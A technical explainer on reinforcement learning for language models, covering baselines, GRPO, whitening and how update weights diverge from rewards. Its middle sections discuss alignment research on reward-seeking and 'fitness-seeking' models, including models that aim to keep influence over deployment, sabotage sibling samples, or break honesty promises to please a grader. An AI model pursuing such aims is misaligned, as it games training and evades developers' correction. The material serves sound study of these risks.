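# How normalized, ranked and filtered training signals separate reinforcement from reward

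## How reinforcement learning turns a reward into a change in the model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and is adjusted by a training algorithm so that high-scoring attempts become more common. Companies that build large language models use it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like an answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they come from an automatic checker, which compares the final answer with the known correct answer or runs tests on code.

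The reward is the score given to a sample, which is one answer drawn from the model during training. Reinforcement is how much a training update increases that sample's probability. The two often rise together, and people tend to use the words interchangeably. But the training algorithm processes the reward in several steps before updating the model, so an answer can receive a high reward and gain hardly any probability, or receive a positive reward and become less likely.

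### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

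Suppose the prompt is an algebra problem. The training software draws a group of four answers from the policy, with some randomness so that they differ, and a checker gives the second answer a reward of 1 and the others a reward of 0. The software then subtracts a reference value, called the baseline, from each reward. If the baseline is the group's average reward, 0.25, the differences are −0.25, 0.75, −0.25 and −0.25. Each difference is called an advantage. It usually serves as the update weight, which sets whether the update pushes the probability of that answer up or down, and how strongly.

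Next, the software computes a gradient for each answer. The gradient lists how a small change in each of the model's parameters, of which there may be billions, would change the logarithm of that answer's probability. The software multiplies each gradient by the answer's update weight and averages the results over the samples. An optimizer then moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. The updated model answers the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

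Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions from a set of about 144,000. They sampled 64 answers to each question and updated the model once after each round of sampling. The model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### The basic update

Ronald Williams published the rule behind this step in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. With x for the prompt, y for the sampled answer, π for the policy, θ for its parameters, r for the reward, b for the baseline and α for the step size, it reads:

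Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is α, the offset reinforcement is r − b, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient term. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Williams probably chose the word first and fitted the phrase to it afterwards.

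That last term, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of answer y fastest. A positive update weight moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative weight moves them in the opposite direction. The reward affects only the sign and length of a single sample's push.

The logarithm lets a trainer estimate the gradient of the average reward from samples. The average reward of the policy is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all possible answers, and its gradient is the sum of r(y) · ∇π(y). There are far too many possible answers to compute that sum. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇ log π(y), so the sum is also the average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y) over answers drawn from the policy, which a trainer can estimate from a handful of draws. The logarithm also stops common answers from gaining merely by turning up often, because a frequent answer gets more pushes but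 each push is proportionally weaker.

### Why a baseline leaves the expected update alone

Subtracting b from every reward adds the term −b · ∇ log π(y) to each sample's update. Averaged over the policy's own answers, this term vanishes, in three steps:

Σ π(y) · b · ∇ log π(y) = b · Σ ∇π(y) = b · ∇ Σ π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This holds as long as b does not depend on which answer the model sampled, so b can differ from prompt to prompt.

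For example, a small policy might have only three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Three adjustable numbers, the logits, produce these probabilities through the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, and with respect to each other logit it is minus that other answer's probability. The rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.25 for C, so every answer gets a positive reward. The average reward is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.6, which is the baseline in the last column. The step size is 1.

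| Answer drawn | Probability | Reward | Gradient of log-probability on logits A, B, C | Update without baseline | Update with baseline 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0.25, −0.15, −0.10) | (−0.05, 0.03, 0.02) |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (−0.50, 0.70, −0.20) | (−0.20, 0.28, −0.08) |
| C | 0.2 | 0.25 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (−0.125, −0.075, 0.20) | (0.175, 0.105, −0.28) |
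| Average over draws | | 0.6 | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.05, 0.12, −0.07) | (−0.05, 0.12, −0.07) |

The average update, shown in the bottom row, is the same with and without the baseline. Applying it changes the probabilities to about 0.475, 0.338 and 0.186, and raises the average reward from 0.600 to 0.622. Answer A becomes less likely even though its reward is positive, because that reward, 0.5, is below the policy's average.

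The individual rows differ a great deal, however. If the trainer draws only A and uses no baseline, A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.594. With the baseline, the same draw and reward lower it to 0.481. Without a baseline, A's probability falls in the long run only because the updates from drawing B are larger and outweigh those from drawing A, and a trainer who takes few samples may not draw B for a while. Baselines are useful in practice because they reduce this noise. In the example, the variance of the update to A's logit drops from 0.107 to 0.017.

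Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, give a formula for the baseline that minimizes variance, which is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared length of each answer's gradient. For the three-answer policy this baseline is 0.61, so using the average reward, 0.6, loses little. They warn that the gap may be larger in language models, where failed answers are often longer than successful ones.

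The proof assumes that the policy whose gradient the trainer computes is also the policy that wrote the answers, which is not true in real systems. Large training runs use separate software to write answers and to compute gradients, often with different numerical precision and with slightly outdated parameters in the copy that writes. If the writing copy gives answer A a probability of 0.50 and the training copy gives it 0.45, a constant reward of 1, which carries no information, pushes A's logit up by 0.05 on average.

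Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this push drift. They split the expected update at each token into drift, which depends on the rewards only through their mean, and a signal term, which is the covariance between reward and gradient. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, using a deliberately perturbed copy to write the answers. Training was least stable with plain rewards of 1 and 0, and most stable with rewards centred on the group's mean, which shrinks the drift but doesn't remove it. In practice, then, the level of the baseline affects the expected update to the degree that the writing copy and the trained copy disagree.

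### Three things that go by the name of reinforcement

In Williams's acronym REINFORCE, "reinforcement" means the reward itself. Writers today use the word for at least three other quantities, which can differ in sign.

The update weight, which Shao and colleagues call the gradient coefficient, is the magnitude of the penalty or reinforcement that a training method applies to a piece of data. In ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, this weight is always 1. In a method that trains only on the policy's correct answers, it is the same for every correct answer and zero for the rest. Shao and colleagues' method varies the weight with the reward, and this method did better than uniform weights in their comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The update weight is easy to log because the software computes it for every sample.

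Another quantity is the change in the sample's log-probability after the update, which is what "reinforcement" means when used on its own. This change also depends on the other samples in the batch. Suppose the trainer draws A and B from the three-answer policy, uses no baseline and averages the two updates. A's update weight is +0.5 and B's is +1. A's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.438 because B's update lowers it more than A's own update raises it. To a first approximation, the change in an answer's log-probability is the average, over the samples in the batch, of each sample's weight times the inner product of its gradient with that answer's gradient. For A this gives (0.5 × 0.38 − 1 × 0.42) / 2 = −0.115, while the exact change is −0.133.

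In a real model the inner products may be positive or negative. Two answers that share most of their reasoning tend to become more likely together, and a mediocre answer can become more likely because it resembles a good one. The probabilities of unsampled answers change too. Decugis and colleagues point out that pushing a sampled token down through the softmax raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability, whether or not the token is good.

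An update also changes how often a kind of behaviour occurs. Suppose that answers B and C both cite a source and A does not. After the average update in the table, C has lost probability, but the share of answers with a source has risen from 0.500 to 0.525. Someone who watched only C would wrongly conclude that training discourages citing. The difference between the change in a single answer and the change in a behaviour can be much larger in a language model, because all prompts share the same parameters. Shao and colleagues used only English questions in their reinforcement learning, so no Chinese answer had an update weight, yet accuracy on a Chinese mathematics test rose from 84.6% to 88.8%.

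This last quantity matters most for what a trained model comes to pursue, and it is also the hardest to predict from the training log. An answer's gradient sums over thousands of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the reward. Any habits that happen to accompany a successful answer are reinforced as much as the step that made it succeed.

### PPO, leave-one-out baselines and GRPO

The methods that followed REINFORCE use the same basic form of update. They differ mainly in how they compute the baseline and in how much one batch can change the policy.

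Early language-model training with human feedback relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017. Its baseline comes from a value network, a second model that learns to predict the eventual reward from each point in an answer, so every token can have its own advantage. This requires training another large network and holding it in memory. PPO also makes several updates from the same batch of samples and limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective.

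Leave-one-out baselines avoid that drawback. The trainer draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. An answer's own reward is never part of its baseline, so the proof above applies exactly. *Back to Basics* (2024) argued for returning to this kind of simple REINFORCE-style training for language models.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, appeared in *DeepSeekMath* the same year. It also does without a value network. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the sample in question, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

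advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of the answer receives this one number. Including the sample's own reward in the mean does little harm to the proof, because it only scales the advantage by a constant. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for a group of G samples, subtracting the group mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage, which compares each sample with the average of the others. In the algebra example, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 against the group mean and 1 against the average of the other three. Each wrong answer has −0.25 and −0.33. Both ratios are three quarters, and a slightly larger step size makes up for the difference.

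Group comparison is now the usual choice. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a recipe for research agents, uses GRPO with its original limit on probability changes and its original KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a fixed reference model. *Thomson* (2026) uses a variant called GSPO, which keeps GRPO's advantage but measures the change in probability over the whole answer instead of token by token. Its stated reason for normalizing within each group is that the training mixture combines collections of tasks whose rewards have different scales. The algorithm behind Kimi K2, analysed in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), uses the average reward of the sampled responses as its baseline. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a recipe for operations-research models, kept ordinary centring on the group mean after trying three alternatives in runs of 200 updates.

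Much of the recent work addresses the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. Lambert reports that the major open-source frameworks now correct for it by reweighting each token, with a cap on the weight, and that many leading labs have quietly adopted the correction that Marek and Ryabinin proposed. He also notes that KL penalties have become less common in training reasoning models.

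### Moving weight around, or changing the goal

These devices fall into two classes, which differ in how much a gap between reward and reinforcement can matter. Decugis and colleagues write the advantage for right-or-wrong rewards as c(p) · (r − b), where p is the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are correct. The baseline b only shifts weight among the samples. It can turn a push up into a push down, as it did for answer A, and it affects the noise and stability of training, but the expected direction is still toward higher average accuracy. They place nine weightings in this class, including REINFORCE and the leave-one-out baseline.

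By contrast, the factor c(p) sets how much each prompt counts, so it changes what training optimizes. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has this effect, and Bay and Yearick identify it as the only step that makes GRPO's objective differ from plain accuracy.

Suppose a policy solves one prompt 10% of the time and another half the time, and each answer's update weight is c times the difference between its reward and the prompt's solve rate, p. When c is 1, a correct answer has a weight of 0.9 on the hard prompt and 0.5 on the easier one. But correct answers to the hard prompt are rare, and the overall strength of a prompt's update is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the hard prompt and 0.25 for the easier one. When c is 1/p, as in the MaxRL method, the weights become 9 and 1 and the strengths 0.9 and 0.5, so the hard prompt affects the model more. The reward for a correct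 answer is 1 throughout. Training with c equal to 1 raises the average of p over the prompts, while training with c equal to 1/p raises the average of its logarithm. When the model cannot improve on both prompts at once, the two rules can favour different policies.

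## Aiming at reward and aiming at reinforcement

A trained model does not necessarily pursue what its training rule optimizes. It may earn high rewards because it tries to, or because it has picked up habits that happen to earn them. Debates about the goals of advanced models have mostly focused on whether a model could come to aim at reward. But an update can reinforce a poorly rewarded answer more than a well rewarded one, so a model could also aim at reinforcement, and it might then act differently from a model that aims at reward.

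### Reward as a cause of habits

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made the best-known case for separating reward from motive in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which discusses policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Suppose a person rewards a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. When the robot does this, its network recognizes an object near the centre of its view and starts an arm movement. The update strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those are about trash. The reward only scales the update, so the formula alone does not make the network want reward. If the robot later works out that a button delivers the reward, Turner sees no reason why it should press the button, because training has strengthened its trash-related habits and not any thought about buttons.

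Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. He adds that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but few people aim for it. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one of them.

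Turner's argument assumed that a network early in training has no thoughts about reward for an update to strengthen. In a note added in 2025, he concedes that pretraining gives language models such thoughts, and that training with human feedback may well strengthen them. The essayist Gwern had disputed the broader thesis, arguing that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms (see the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*). Turner's point about the formula still holds despite both objections, because the way reward enters an update doesn't determine the trained model's goal. That goal could be reward itself, something that accompanies it, such as a finished task, or something further along the chain from reward to behaviour.

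### Three things a policy could seek

In January 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described several aims along that chain in *Fitness-Seekers*. He uses "fitness-seeker" to mean a model whose final goal is to influence behaviour in deployment, or to bring about some close cause of that influence, such as reward. He distinguishes three main types.

A reward-on-the-episode seeker chooses actions that lead to higher reward on the current training episode. Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so an episode need not match a transcript. If a model solves a task and then reviews its own work for a separate reward, the solution and the review belong to different episodes. Several transcripts can also form a single episode if their combined result determines a shared reward.

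A return-on-the-action seeker cares about a single action. The return at step t adds up the rewards from that step onwards and usually counts later ones for less:

G_t = r_t + γ · r_{t+1} + γ² · r_{t+2} + … + γ^(T−t) · r_T

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discount factor controls how much credit an early decision gets for a late outcome (*Policy Gradient Steering*, 2026). A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds 0.35 to the return if γ is 0.9, and the full 1 if γ is 1. In the simplest policy gradient methods, training strengthens each action in proportion to its return.

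A deployment influence seeker wants to shape what the deployed model does, and will give up reward to do so. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the model that affects its actions, and the pattern's influence as the degree to which those actions depend on it. The paper describes an experiment, the "honest test", that would distinguish influence seekers from reward seekers. Developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-on-the-episode seeker accepts, even though it knows that the developers will try to remove this tendency before deployment. An influence seeker refuses, because accepting would make it lose its influence on the deployed model.

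### Why one final reward makes two of these aims coincide

Language-model training usually gives one reward, R, at the end of the episode. With γ at 1, the return is then R at every step, so a reward-on-the-episode seeker and a return-on-the-action seeker make the same choices. Mallen concludes that such training cannot favour one over the other based on their behaviour, so either could emerge.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an action that leads to a reward of 0.8 five steps later has a return of 0.47, while one that leads to a reward of 1 ten steps later has a return of 0.35. Because of this discounting, a return-on-the-action seeker would take the quicker, smaller reward, while a reward-on-the-episode seeker would wait for the larger one.

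An episode can have rewards at several steps without conflict between its actions. Mallen points out that with exponential discounting, a return-on-the-action seeker has no reason to interfere with its later decisions, because every step weighs the remaining rewards in the same proportions. Conflict arises when part of the reward counts toward only one action's return. Mallen's example is a training technique in which an overseer adds an approval score to each action's return. Suppose a model first picks a plan and then carries it out, with γ at 1. Plan A leads to a final reward of 1 and an approval score of 0.1 for the planning step. Plan B leads to a final reward of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5. The planning step's return is 1.1 for A and 1.3 for B, so a return-on-the-action seeker picks B. The step that carries out the plan gets only the final reward, so its return would have been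 higher with A. Mallen notes that clipping, a common limit on updates, can produce similar conflicts by accident.

Modern training adds steps between the return and the change in an action's probability. Under GRPO, an answer can have a return of 1 and an update weight of zero. A reinforcement-aiming policy therefore aims at a later consequence than a return-on-the-action seeker does, because it chooses what it expects training to strengthen most. Unlike an influence seeker, it ignores whether the developers later retrain or discard the model.

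### Acting as if

A model can have any of these aims without reasoning about it. Mallen's return-on-the-action seeker only has to behave as though it wants return, and training could have stored most of the necessary reasoning as habit. He does think limits on computation make this aim somewhat less plausible when an action is a single token. A model might work harder on difficult problems because past updates gave success on them unusually large weights. It would then act like a reinforcement-aiming policy on those problems without thinking about update weights. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise treat a motivation as a way of predicting a model's outputs from its inputs, and do not claim that the network contains a corresponding component.

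*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. Under this definition, a model is reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores it) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition applies to a model in a given context, since the same model might rely on habit in ordinary chat and reason about graders in coding tasks.

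To measure it, they took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and completing the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect may not be general. vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

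In these experiments, some trained models acted on beliefs about which behaviour their grader would score highly. A policy that deliberately aimed at reinforcement would also need to know how training turns scores into updates, which the experiments did not test.

### What the idealized policy knows and controls

Real models will have mixed motives, and Mallen does not expect clear-cut versions of his types. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, he attributes much of the danger to models that are only partly fitness-seeking. Pure cases still help show which motives a training device encourages, provided the assumptions are explicit.

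Assume the policy knows it is in training. It also knows the formula that turns rewards into update weights, the group size, and its usual success rate on the prompt. For each answer it might give, it knows the possible rewards and their probabilities. It does not see the group's other samples, which the software draws separately.

We also assume that the policy controls only its own answer and the effort it puts into that answer. It cannot alter the checker, the formula or the other samples' scores unless a particular training setup allows it. Mallen mentions that a policy aiming to outscore its sibling samples might sabotage them, which it could do only in such a setup.

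The policy evaluates an answer by its expected weight in the next update, which is a proxy for the actual change in the answer's probability. That change is harder to predict.

### Strengthening a sample, an action or a disposition

A policy that aims at reinforcement could aim to strengthen the exact answer it is writing, one action within that answer, or the disposition behind it, which is a general tendency that shows up in many answers. As with the answers that cited a source, the same update can strengthen one of these and weaken another. Suppose the software samples four answers to a mathematics problem and uses their mean reward, 0.7, as the baseline.

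| Sample | Opens by restating the problem | Checks its result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | yes | no | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.8 | +0.1 |

Sample 1 has the highest reward and the largest positive weight. Samples 1, 2 and 3 all restate the problem, and their advantages add up to −0.1. Samples 1 and 2 come from the disposition to check results, and their advantages add up to −0.2. A policy aiming to strengthen sample 1 would succeed, but one aiming to strengthen its habit of checking would fail, because the update weakens that habit even though it produced the best answer in the group.

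This happens because the advantages sum to zero, so any total for the samples with a trait is matched by an equal and opposite total for those without it. For a group of G samples, k of which have the trait,

total advantage of samples with the trait = k(G − k)/G · (mean reward with it − mean reward without it)

For checking, the total is 2 × 2/4 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.2. If all four samples had checked their results, k would equal G and the total would be zero. A trait that every sample shares therefore gains no net weight from the group, whatever the rewards. For a given difference in mean reward, the total is furthest from zero when half the group has the trait.

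In simple cases, the totals directly determine how training pushes the model. Suppose the policy makes a single softmax choice about whether to restate the problem, and restates it with probability q. Each sample that restates the problem pushes that option's logit by its advantage times (1 − q), and each sample that does not pushes it by its advantage times −q. The terms containing q sum to zero because the group's advantages sum to zero. The remaining push is the total advantage of the samples that restate the problem, which is −0.1, or −0.025 when averaged over the four samples, for any q.

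A similar constraint holds for the policy as a whole. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, divide an answer's probability after an update by its probability before. This ratio averages exactly 1 over the answers the old policy would give, so some answers can become more likely only if others become less likely. For any trait that can be determined from the answer alone, the change in its average level equals the covariance between the trait and the ratio. They trained a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, using a reward that depended on an answer's quality and never on the trait. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good answers and less common when it tended to occur in poor ones.

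A policy that aims to strengthen only its current sample can treat the rewards of the other three samples as given. If it aims to strengthen a disposition, the other samples also express that disposition, so whatever leads to one kind of answer in the current sample will often lead to the same kind in the others. The disposition matters more for later behaviour, but the sample is easier to calculate, so it makes sense to work out first what would favour the sample and then ask whether the disposition would gain as well.

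### Three questions for each training device

A method that separates reward from update weight can change the policy's choices in three ways, and each suggests a question to ask about the method. The examples for the first and last questions use a fixed baseline of 0.4.

Capping the weights can change which answers are best for a reinforcement-aiming policy on a given prompt. With the baseline alone, answers with guaranteed rewards of 0.8 and 1 get weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so the policy picks the answer with the higher reward, as a reward-aiming policy does. If a rule caps all weights at 0.3, both answers get 0.3, and the reinforcement-aiming policy no longer has any reason to prefer the better one.

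A policy that aims at reinforcement may divide its effort among prompts differently from one that aims at reward. Under the MaxRL weighting, a correct answer's weight exceeds a wrong one's by 10 on a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, and by 2 on a prompt that it solves half the time. Suppose extra work on either prompt would raise the chance of success by five percentage points. The expected reward rises by 0.05 either way, but the expected weight rises by 0.5 on the hard prompt and by 0.1 on the easier one. A policy aiming at reinforcement would therefore work on the hard prompt first. This matters only if something other than the reward limits effort, such as a fixed amount of computation shared by several prompts. If the reward includes a penalty for length, the weighting scales the penalty along with everything else, and the best amount of effort on each prompt stays the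 same.

Changing how rewards are converted into training weights can change how attractive risk is. Suppose a safe answer always earns 0.5, while a gamble earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, so their expected rewards are equal. If the only change is to subtract a baseline of 0.4, their expected weights are equal too. The safe answer gets 0.1, and the gamble gets 0.6 or −0.4, which also averages 0.1. If a rule also caps weights at 0.3, the gamble's average falls to −0.05 and the policy should choose the safe answer. If the rule instead replaces negative weights with zero, the gamble's average rises to 0.3 and the policy should take the risk.

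## Subtracting the average and why the level of reward drops out

Nearly every current method for training language models subtracts an average from the reward. The average may be over the rewards for answers to the same prompt or for a batch of answers to many prompts. Either way, the overall level of the rewards drops out, and only the differences between them matter.

### Two averages

Group centring is the first step of GRPO, r − group mean, without the division that follows. Whitening over a batch uses every sample in the batch, whatever its prompt, and also divides by the standard deviation. The results have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one:

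advantage = (r − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

If a trainer adds a constant c to every reward, the mean also rises by c, so (r + c) − (mean + c) equals r − mean. The standard deviation depends only on distances from the mean, so it doesn't change either. Rewards of 100 and 101 therefore produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Whitening also cancels a change of scale, so rewards of −1 and 1 produce the same advantages too.

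Some recipes combine the two steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, calls this two-step normalization. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a version that subtracts the group mean and then whitens the results over a minibatch, the part of a batch used for one update. If the minibatch contains only whole groups, the centred rewards already average zero, so whitening only rescales them.

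### A correct answer pushed down, a wrong one pushed up

Mistral's scoring rules show how far reward and update weight can diverge. An answer in the wrong format gets 0. The right format earns 0.1, a correct solution earns another 0.9, and a very long answer loses up to 0.1. (A small bonus for keeping to one language is left out here.)

Suppose all four answers to an easy problem are correct but long, and their rewards after the length penalty are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. On a hard problem, all four answers are wrong and only the first has the right format, so the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The group means are 0.9375 and 0.025. The table shows the advantages if these eight samples make up the whole batch.

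| Sample | Reward | Group centring | Batch whitening | Group centring, then batch whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, each of three | 0.95 | +0.0125 | +1.02 | +0.37 |
| Easy problem, the fourth | 0.90 | −0.0375 | +0.92 | −1.10 |
| Hard problem, the first | 0.10 | +0.075 | −0.83 | +2.19 |
| Hard problem, each of three | 0 | −0.025 | −1.05 | −0.73 |

With group centring, a correct answer with a reward of 0.90 gets a negative weight. A wrong answer with a reward of 0.10 gets a positive weight, six times that of any answer that scored 0.95. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that group normalization reinforces an answer for beating others to the same prompt, so a high absolute reward is not enough.

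Batch whitening reverses both signs, but this changes the update less than it seems to. Suppose the policy makes a single softmax choice between two answers on the easy problem. The better answer scores 0.95 and has probability 0.75, and the worse one scores 0.90 and has probability 0.25. The four samples, three of the better answer and one of the worse, are then a typical draw. Under batch whitening, the first three push the better answer's logit up by 3 × 1.02 × 0.25 = 0.77, and the fourth pushes it down by 0.92 × 0.75 = 0.69. The net push is +0.08, so the worse answer becomes less likely despite its weight of +0.92. Centring on the group and dividing by the same standard deviation gives the same net push.

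### Pushes that cancel

The difference between the two averages is clearest when every sample scores 1 on an easy prompt and 0 on a hard one. Group centring gives every sample an advantage of zero. If the batch contains equally many samples from each prompt, its mean is 0.5, and subtracting it gives +0.5 to every answer on the easy prompt and −0.5 to every answer on the hard one.

Suppose the policy has two correct answers to the easy prompt, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Drawing A raises A's logit by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and drawing B lowers A's logit by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The average change is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. The weight is +0.5 for both answers, so it acts like a constant baseline and has no effect on average. The same happens on the hard prompt with the signs reversed.

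In any single update, though, the sampled answer does gain. If the trainer draws only B, with a step size of 1, B's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.36. But the average push is zero for every parameter, so these weights don't systematically strengthen any disposition, on this prompt or on others. A training log that showed +0.5 for every answer to the easy prompt would be misleading about what the model was learning.

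A mismatch between the copy of the model that writes the answers and the copy being trained still causes the drift that Marek and Ryabinin described. With batch centring, the drift can also occur on very easy and very hard prompts, where the average weight stays well away from zero.

The pushes also add noise. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) treats the average as an estimate of the policy's expected reward on each prompt. The group mean estimates this directly but from only a few samples, while the batch mean is steadier but ignores differences between prompts. Whenever rewards vary within prompts and expected rewards differ between them, a weighted average of the two means reduces variance more than either alone. The best weighting puts more weight on the batch mean when prompts have similar expected rewards and more on the group mean when they don't.

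### How whitening entered training from human feedback

Whitening came to language models from older work with PPO. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) documented it while reproducing OpenAI's early research on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and listed more than twenty details of the procedure, three of which shift or rescale the training signal.

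The first is a shift of the reward model, whose scores are meaningful only up to a constant. Following OpenAI, they chose the constant so that human-written reference summaries scored zero on average. If the constant applied to every reward, centring would cancel it. But a summary that never reached its end marker got a fixed reward of −1, so the shift changed how unfinished summaries compared with finished ones. In one of their examples, a finished summary from the model before reinforcement learning scored −3.4, well below the −1 for an unfinished one.

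The second, reward whitening, was optional. OpenAI's code subtracted the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation and then added the mean back. With this step, the trained models produced shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5, used as the judge, picked them less often. For summaries of similar length, the results were about the same with and without whitening.

The shorter summaries may have an arithmetical cause, though the experiment did not isolate it. In this setup every token's reward includes a KL penalty, and the last token's also includes the reward model's score. The procedure turns each token's reward r into r/s + m(1 − 1/s), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. The second term is the same for every token, so a 50-token summary receives it twice as many times as a 25-token one. This changes how long and short summaries compare, whereas a constant added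 once to every summary would drop out of the comparison.

The third detail is advantage whitening, which subtracts the mean and does not add it back. It became common in PPO training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes it as a step within each minibatch, while the training library *OpenRLHF* (2024) computes the mean and standard deviation across all the machines in a run. These estimates are noisy in a small minibatch, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* names as one reason why PPO often trains more stably with large batches.

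### Group against batch statistics in recent experiments

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the fullest case for batch statistics in *REINFORCE++*. They argue that GRPO encourages overfitting because it trains a policy to produce answers that beat the others in their group instead of answers that earn a high reward overall. Their basic method whitens over the whole batch and can work with one answer per prompt. A second version subtracts the group mean first and then whitens over the batch.

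They tested the basic method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using 20,000 prompts and a reward model trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. With one answer per prompt, it scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, while GRPO scored 46.8 with four. The differences were larger when they trained on only 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested on the 2025 competition.

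| Method | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| REINFORCE++ | 71.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% |

In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems with Python. The version with the group mean averaged 24.10% over five benchmarks, compared with 22.58% for GRPO and 21.85% for PPO.

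The version that did best with Python also subtracts the group mean, so these results don't show that subtracting it causes overfitting. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, and in the Python test it used a different KL penalty. Either difference could account for some of the gap.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, varied the mean and the standard deviation separately. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems at different levels of difficulty. They used batches of 128 prompts with eight answers each and measured progress on six mathematics benchmarks. For models that had not been instruction-tuned, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked best. On easy problems, nearly all rewards soon became equal, so the standard deviation shrank and dividing by it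 made the updates too large. Leaving out the division made training more stable on these problems but made little difference on hard ones.

They found that full batch whitening did poorly with rewards of 0 and 1 but recovered with rewards of −1 and 1. This is hard to explain, because their own formula gives identical advantages in the two cases. An unreported difference in the setup or ordinary variation between runs may be responsible, so the result is weak evidence that the scale of the reward matters under whitening.

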